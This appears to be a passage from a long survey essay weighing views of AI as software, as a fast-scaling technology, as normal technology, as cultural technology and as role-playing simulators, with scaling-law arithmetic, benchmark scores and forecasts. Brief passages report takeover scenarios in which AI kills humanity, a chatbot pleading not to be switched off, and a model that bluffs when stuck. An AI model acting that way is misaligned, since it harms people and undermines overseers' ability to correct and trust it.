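In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and write text, and grouping them lets sellers suggest that a single technology does all of these things. The argument also gives people who take the rapid-progress view a reason for caution, since progress in one of these areas need not carry over to another.

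Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, restated its purpose in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (March 2026). People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they infer that a model that writes fluently is intelligent. Mitchell calls this "an error in logic" that the phrase "stochastic parrot" was meant to name.

OpenAI then published hundreds of findings in mathematics within a few months, many of them on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, according to Thompson (2026) in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*. Neither Bender nor Chiang showed any sign of having changed position in remarks they made that autumn. In a social media post on 20 September, Bender (2026) questioned the promise that AI frees up people's time and still wrote of tasks that people "can supposedly offload to software systems". In October, Chiang spoke to the novelist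 Charlie Jane Anders for *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026). When asked how to write about AI without adding to the hype, Chiang said one option was fiction about how language models "are crap". Chiang also found it useful to think of AI as a political project that takes power away from individuals.

These remarks are about what AI is for and whom it benefits, which a theorem can't settle. Mitchell's point also still holds, but a proof is right or wrong however well it reads, so nobody has to infer ability from fluency in that case. The results count against Lovelace's denial that a machine could reach new mathematical truths, and against any strong version of the claim that AI is limited by its training data.

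They also cast doubt on a distinction Chiang drew in an interview, Erickson's *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), because the systems behind the new mathematics are generative AI. Chiang accepted a physicist's suggestion that machine learning could reveal patterns scientists can't see, as the electron microscope does, but added that generative AI doesn't work this way.

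Some critics have grown tired of defending the word "parrot". *On flocks*, from Salvaggio's newsletter Cybernetic Forests, includes an exchange with Bender that began when Salvaggio posted that using the phrase brings objections from "a hundred AI bros". Salvaggio thought the phrase wasn't worth the trouble when other metaphors were available.

### Minds, data and responsibility

Describing AI as software helps people avoid seeing a mind in a product. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that current models strengthen this effect, which they compare to seeing faces in clouds. Even people who know they are talking to a computer may respond as if it had a mind. Grammar may contribute, since the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is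 the capital of France" treats ChatGPT as a speaker. Freire and colleagues want people to judge each ability on evidence about how the system works, rather than reject every comparison with a mind. Describing AI as software makes it easier to ask for that evidence.

This view also gives people a reason to check the data. Amazon tested a program for rating job applicants that marked down CVs containing the word "women's" because it had been trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men. Someone who thought of the program as an independent judge of talent might never have examined those applications.

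The view's most practical advantage is that it keeps responsibility with the people who make and run a system. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020, assigning responsibility this way depended on the programs being deterministic. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. One night in April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the supply of market prices. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had chosen in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's software, which was automatically closing some customers' positions, bought ether for them at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

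Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. But no person at either company had agreed to the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it to do, so they looked at what the programmer had known or believed from writing the program up to the time of the trades. The programmer had chosen the price as a precaution and had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. B2C2 won on the contract claim, with one of the five judges dissenting. This approach would be hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer decides beforehand what it will write in a given situation. The trial judge had limited the approach to deterministic programs for much the same reason.

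*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), decided by a tribunal in British Columbia, reached a similar result. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Its reply was that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, which was false, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The ruling did not depend on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada had not explained, or on whether a person had written its reply.

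### If nobody wrote the rules

Nobody writes the rules a trained AI model follows, which makes it hard to describe AI as software that follows its programming. In *Let's Stop Treating Algorithms Like They're All Created Equal*, computer scientist Martin Erwig illustrates the problem with a recipe. If a dish is too salty, the cook can find the line that adds salt and change the amount. A trained model has no such line, so its developers can only train it again on other data, which may introduce other biases. Erwig therefore objects to blaming "algorithms" in general for the faults of learned ones.

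Defenders of the software view can reply that people still choose the data, the goal and the use. OpenAI's staff did not ask for goblins, but they wrote the reward, decided how to apply it and released the models. Freire and colleagues offer the term "agentic tool" for systems like these, which can pursue goals with some independence while people set their objectives, limits and conditions of use.

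This answer is good on responsibility but weaker on prediction, because someone can choose the data, the goal and the use carefully and still not know what the model will do. It can also lead people to focus on the wrong choice. Lin points to the academic publisher SAGE, whose AI policy warns authors that a model trained on data up to a certain year may have incomplete knowledge. That is true of what the model learned in training, but many products search the web before they answer, so it would be more useful for an author to find out how a given product gets and checks its facts.

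The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Its introductory notes exclude systems that only follow rules people have written for carrying out operations automatically, so the definition covers a language model but not a payroll program that applies fixed formulas. The notes do include programs that draw inferences from knowledge that experts have encoded by hand. The Act places duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, must train them on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

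## The case for seeing AI as a fast-improving technology

Nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. People who hold the rapid-progress view start from this fact, which fits poorly with the software view. If abilities come from training, developers can get more of them by training on a larger scale, without first working out how each ability works.

### General methods and more computing power

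Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back on 70 years of AI research, he concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". This is because computing power keeps getting cheaper, though researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount. Within a single project, building human knowledge into a program may be the only way to improve it. But a few years later, far more computing power is available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

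One of Sutton's examples is chess. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The example supports only half of the rapid-progress view, because Deep Blue gained from computing power without being trained as language models are. It was ordinary software. People wrote its search procedure, and grandmasters helped them improve how it judged positions.

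Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, explained the scaling hypothesis at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event in March 2025. In his account, a fairly simple algorithm gets better at all kinds of mental tasks when it is trained with more computing power and more data. He said it was hard to convey how unlikely this had seemed in 2019.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), contrasts AI with ordinary software. In Pachocki's account, the techniques used in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. That process is simpler and less interpretable than the set of techniques, each targeting a particular capability, that AI may look like from a distance. Chiang also compared ChatGPT to compression, in order to play it down, but granted that the best way to compress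 a million sums is to learn arithmetic. Pachocki expects better compression to keep forcing models to learn things of that kind.

### Grown more than built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing critics of AI development, similarly describe AIs as grown and not crafted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers control the conditions of growth, such as data and scoring, but do not design the resulting mechanisms.

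They draw very different conclusions from this shared description. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) argued that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. In a 2025 essay, Amodei is more worried: he expects something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and is very concerned about using such systems before people better understand how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares think understanding will come far too late. They argue that a superhuman AI grown with anything like current methods would have aims nobody chose and would kill everyone, so they want governments to stop its development.

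*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a month-by-month forecast of the alarming version. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI models to help build the next one sooner. By March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than its best engineers, and by the end of that year it has one that is far better than people at everything. In one ending, the companies keep racing and AI kills humanity in 2030. In the other, they slow down and a small group of people keeps control. When they wrote the scenario, the forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

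### The scaling formula

The scaling hypothesis has a quantitative form. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict a model's loss from the size of the run. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this curve:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

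N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict the next word of a real sentence every time. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, which gave the formula its usual name, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion raised to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. The 1.4 trillion tokens raised to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by that is 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. The same arithmetic for other sizes gives these results:

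| Weights | Training tokens | Penalty for few weights | Penalty for little text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The 280-billion-weight model in the first row is Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used roughly as much computing power as Chinchilla. The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, the smaller model, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This was a real success because the largest model used to fit the formula had only 16 billion weights. The formula's exact numbers are less reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the curve in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got an exponent for data of 0.37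 instead of 0.28.

The computing power needed for a training run grows roughly with N times D, so the model in the table's last row would need about a hundred times as much as Chinchilla to bring the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. People impressed by AI progress can cite the table as evidence of dependable improvement, though sceptics can object to how much computing power that improvement requires.

The formula also has a separate term for data. With 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, it predicts that the loss would not fall below 1.85 even if the model had infinitely many weights. Defenders of the software view can therefore cite a formula, fitted by an AI company, in which data limits the model. Those who see AI as improving rapidly can reply that the penalty for limited data shrinks smoothly as the amount of text grows, with no point at which progress stops, though this depends on there being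 more text worth training on.

The formula counts tokens but doesn't measure their quality, which matters a good deal. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more computing power, and better models had the same effect as 3.7 times more. Filtering may matter less at commercial scale, because large models have more capacity to spare for mediocre text. Patel and Han also think model research was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, which their comparison doesn't capture. Still, much of the improvement that people credit to "scale" or to clever algorithms may have come from choosing the text more carefully.

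### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish their loss figures, but on 22 November 2026 Pachocki released OpenAI's, going back to GPT-3.5. They measure how well pretrained models predict code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. The figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to guessing at random among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to guessing among 2.1. Code is more predictable than web text, so these figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94.

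In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Under a fixed scaling law, each further drop should require more compute than the last, so a sudden acceleration needs another explanation.

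The steep stretch in OpenAI's curve may have a mundane explanation. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI was catching up, and the curve should flatten once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small and that its models have not all divided text into tokens in the same way, which can affect the score. A few more models from OpenAI would help to show whether it was catching up or its pace has changed for good. Kaplan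 (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published a falling curve for Anthropic as well.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compares models with downloadable weights on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Ivanov estimates that among models with equal loss, the score still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall.

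### Scores on hard tests

Finding out what models can do also requires testing them on tasks. On three recent tests, the best scores at launch were close to zero. The table compares those scores with the ones Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved in November 2026.

| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 74.2%, with tools |
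| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | 41.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 79% |

Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan and colleagues (2025), consists of very hard questions with short, checkable answers, written by specialists in subjects from mathematics to classics. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), puts an agent into small game-like worlds without instructions, so it has to work out the goal as well as reach it. People could solve all of these worlds when the test came out. The first two scores in the last column come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and the third from Mowshowitz's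 *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The low starting scores are partly by design. Phan and colleagues removed questions that the leading models of the time could already answer, so those models were bound to do badly on the rest. Tools such as web search also raised the later score on that exam relative to the first. A fair estimate of progress on it would be somewhat smaller than the jump from 8% to 74.2%.

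Leaked questions are a more serious problem. Most of the exam has been public since early 2025, and a model that has seen the answers in training, or can look them up, may score well without being able to work them out. But leaks can't explain the whole pattern. Nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index are private, and a leaked answer would be little help in producing an animation to a client's brief. OpenAI also measured its loss on private code.

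Developers can also adapt a test's setup to a particular model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Comparisons between companies should use the lower score. The higher score is a legitimate measure of what the technology can do, as long as it is clear that people helped by designing the setup. Both scores are far above those of eight months earlier, when no leading model had reached 1%.

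### Task length and use at work

METR offers another way to follow progress, rating software tasks by how long they take people. Its usual figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In 2025 METR predicted that this length would double every seven months. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, OpenAI's and xAI's main models of 2025 reached the predicted lengths one to three months early. The length rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to more than two hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three years later.

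These estimates depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and revised the figures for many models. Most stayed within the earlier margins of error, but the trend changed slightly. In the full title of a November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

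Test results can overstate how well AI does real work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote to repair real software faults in the SWE-bench Verified collection. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic checks. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor also say that organisations are slow to adopt even good technology.

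Customers are clearly finding uses for AI products, and their spending is growing quickly. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. The rising rate is less dramatic than it looks, because Anthropic had already been growing about tenfold a year and now makes up a larger share of the total. Revenue also doesn't measure how much work gets done better or faster.

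### The pace at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a rough test of the feedback loop in *AI 2027*. Its staff studied internal scores, computing budgets and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

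The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. It mostly concerns tasks with clear right answers, and outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative.

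Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses it to argue in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI has sped up researchers' work roughly tenfold. In Cotra's reasoning, models improve through more computing power and better methods, and AI speeds up only the methods. If overall progress has doubled, methods must therefore be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' time. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is slightly higher because the easy ideas are found first, so keeping up the pace takes more help every month. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of 12 times. Every step rests on an assumption that could be far off, and people's reports of their own productivity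 are weak evidence. But if the argument is even roughly right, the next doubling could come much sooner than the last.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes that dates from 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so there is no obvious need to invoke them to explain Anthropic's.

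Evidence from the research group Epoch AI fits that reading fairly well. Three of its four measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, based on a test that allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools, rose at a constant rate, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If nostalgebraist is right, the rate of progress increased once and will not keep increasing. METR's staff still credited AI with most of the speed-up after seeing the redacted evidence, and their judgment deserves some weight. Neither explanation implies that progress is slowing.

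### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2024, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the same month that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. After the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility in *The New Yorker* that AI would not get much better.

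Sutskever was close to right at the time about pretraining at OpenAI. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The mistake was to expect ability to level off as well. Reinforcement learning kept improving the models, and pretraining picked up again in 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says OpenAI's figures confirm what Raschka had been telling people throughout 2025. They confirm it for 2026, but OpenAI's curve was nearly flat for most of the period in dispute. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which appeared two months after Newport's article, have since risen from 2.5% to 41.3%.

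Forecasters who expected fast progress have also been wrong, usually by predicting it too early. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true for many teams at Anthropic, but it was not true of programming in general by September 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best scored about 75% that August.

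However, AI research may be speeding up faster than the scenario predicted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's findings on Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also look too cautious about software tasks. By May, a model had nearly reached the task length, at 80% success, that their median forecast gave for the end of 2026.

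The dates set for the boldest predictions have not yet passed. Amodei predicted a "country of geniuses" by the end of 2027, and *AI 2027* predicted an AI master programmer by March of that year. The news site Understanding AI extended METR's trend and projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks in 2028. In February 2026, METR published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032.

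### Ability and behaviour

These curves measure how much models can do and don't predict how they will act. Loss is the clearest example. It is an average over a very large number of predictions, so a fall of 0.01 could come from slightly better guesses at variable names or from much better guesses at the rare lines that require a proof. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but describes them only vaguely. Some individual abilities appear suddenly even when the average loss falls smoothly.

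The curve is even less useful for predicting a model's conduct, because much of that conduct comes from post-training. OpenAI's goblins came from a reward for a nerdy style, and measuring loss on held-out code would not have predicted them. Two companies could train models to the same loss, reward them differently afterwards, and end up with one that admits when it is stuck and another that bluffs. A manager with only the trend to go on can reasonably plan for next year's model to handle longer and harder work, but will have to try it to learn how it behaves.

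## Views that accept parts of both

AI models can improve quickly while the work people do with them changes slowly. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their account of AI on this possibility in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Other writers have drawn on both main views by comparing language models to libraries and markets, to actors, or to programs that nobody wrote.

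### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They describe today's AI as a tool under human control, not something like a new species, and predict that its largest economic effects will take decades. They recommend that people keep treating it as a tool, and that governments make society better at absorbing shocks instead of taking drastic steps against superintelligence, an idea they consider incoherent as usually defined.

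Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, from a World Bank conference, divide the path from laboratory to society into stages.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and abilities | Language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | People making simple apps with AI |
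| Adaptation | Habits, organisations and laws change | Extreme personalisation |

Loss curves and most benchmark scores measure only invention. Products come later, partly because they have to be reliable. For example, the medical records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs in its training data was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

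The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers have since proposed that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Two agents might each book nine trips out of ten correctly, but one might fail only on trips with a stopover while the other fails at random. A travel company could plan around the first agent's mistakes much more easily.

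Adaptation is slower still. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Productivity rose once factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and are a poor guide to current use, but it still matters whether people who have a tool work with it.

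Narayanan and Kapoor explained their position again after GPT-5's lukewarm reception in August 2025 sent new readers to their essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call this reaction strange because their forecast of slow change never depended on AI progress stalling. For the same reason, they argue, a breakthrough should not make anyone doubt the forecast. They deny being AI sceptics and describe their thesis as a very weak claim, almost a tautology.

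That makes the thesis hard to test by looking at what models can do. It would still be wrong if new abilities reorganised whole industries within a few years, and its authors concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Critics also object to the name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the authors expect systems that can eventually replace people in much of what they do. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that AI is therefore continuous with past technologies.

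### The dispute with the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows how much patients' treatment has changed.

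The reply's better argument is that AI companies need no regulator's permission to use their latest model in their own research, so AI could speed up AI research while hospitals and courts lag behind. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the system. A better design does not remove the need to test a drug on patients, and self-driving cars took two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that the delay shows only that current AI needs far more data than people do, which could change.

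Narayanan and Kapoor also do not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people improve with their tools, including AI. This is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to refute, since a forecaster who adopts a better AI tool raises the human score too.

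In November 2025, writers from both sides published a joint essay in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if someone develops and deploys such a system within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. The essay's three contributors from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, all later than their estimates when they published that scenario.

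Their shared short-term forecasts have had mixed results. They thought AI could outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, which looks plausible given this year's scores. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 count against that forecast if mathematics is a science and a system can be independent when people choose its problems. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, and that question is still open.

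Both sides could cite events in 2026 as evidence. Thompson (2026) noted in May, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, that American unemployment was under 5%, economic growth was average, and radiologists' jobs and wages were still rising. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists, even though it used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology.

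*AI 2027* places the key events inside AI companies. By that reasoning, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before matters much more than the unemployment rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor now give self-improvement more attention. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep rising quickly. They announced a research organisation, STABL, whose first question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. In an early test, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents produced from open-ended research. Kapoor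 and colleagues conclude that a gap is growing between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. This fits METR's finding fairly well, because METR's estimate mostly concerns checkable tasks.

### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model gives people access to what others have written, as print and libraries do. It also reorganises that information into a simplified form that people can use, as markets and government departments do. The price of bread, for example, sums up the harvest, the cost of fuel and bakers' wages, so the buyer does not need to know about them. A person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws indirectly on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgements of the workers who rated the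 model's replies.

This account is most persuasive when it explains how something without beliefs or aims could still transform society. Markets and bureaucracies did so, and people also tend to talk about them as if they were agents. Critics often call AI "just software" to play it down, but Farrell and colleagues think the comparison with print suggests AI could matter more. They still reject the idea that scaling will turn these models into intelligent agents.

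These views also make predictions that neither main view makes. One is that models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform. Another is that writers and the companies that distribute their work will fight over money, as they did with earlier media, because each side earns more when the other's contribution costs less.

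In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi, a statistician who co-wrote the joint paper, goes further than that paper and denies that models reason, plan or have goals even in the way a thermostat does. Shalizi compares worrying that they will become uncontrollable to having nightmares about a library's card catalogue running wild. In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Farrell and Shalizi, restated the case and called it a scandal that 1990s science fiction about runaway superintelligence still shapes the debate.

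The best objection is that training does not have to reproduce what people wrote. Shalizi grants in a footnote that developers can aim for a different distribution, and that training on human ratings already does this to some extent. Lin gives clearer cases. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go, and AlphaZero learned chess, without any human games. AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with automatic scoring, matched the best known answers to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several.

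A library contains only proofs that people have already written. Defenders of the comparison between models and libraries can reply that people chose the problems and the rules for checking the answers. That is true, but it does not show that a model only gives people access to information other people have accumulated. The objection about proofs does not weaken the points about money and uniformity.

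### Simulators that play characters

In the forum essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed distinguishing a language model from the characters it produces. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics in a video game, and the characters to the things that move around in it. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues developed a related idea in *Role play with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023).

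Shanahan's group used the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a language model produces its replies. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up. It then names something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A person would normally have picked an object at the start, but the model could play without doing so because at each point it only produced a likely continuation of the game.

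On this view, one model can be polite in one conversation and threatening in the next without its weights changing, because the preceding text fits a different character. Changing the opening text should therefore change the model's behavior in ways that a description of its general ability would not reveal. A chatbot that pleads not to be switched off may be playing a part common in science fiction. Shanahan's group warned that a character could still do real harm if it had access to email or money.

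Post-training is a difficulty for this view because it pushes a model towards one assistant character, and because reinforcement learning rewards results whether or not a character would plausibly achieve them. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins also spread beyond its Nerdy personality, which suggests that the characters are not fully separate, presumably because they all share the same weights.

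### Software 2.0

Karpathy offered a different compromise in the essay *Software 2.0* (2017), which calls hand-written instructions "Software 1.0". In Software 2.0, the programmer sets a goal, collects examples and chooses the rough structure of a neural network, and the trained weights are the program. In this view, people still make software, but they do much of the programming by choosing data.

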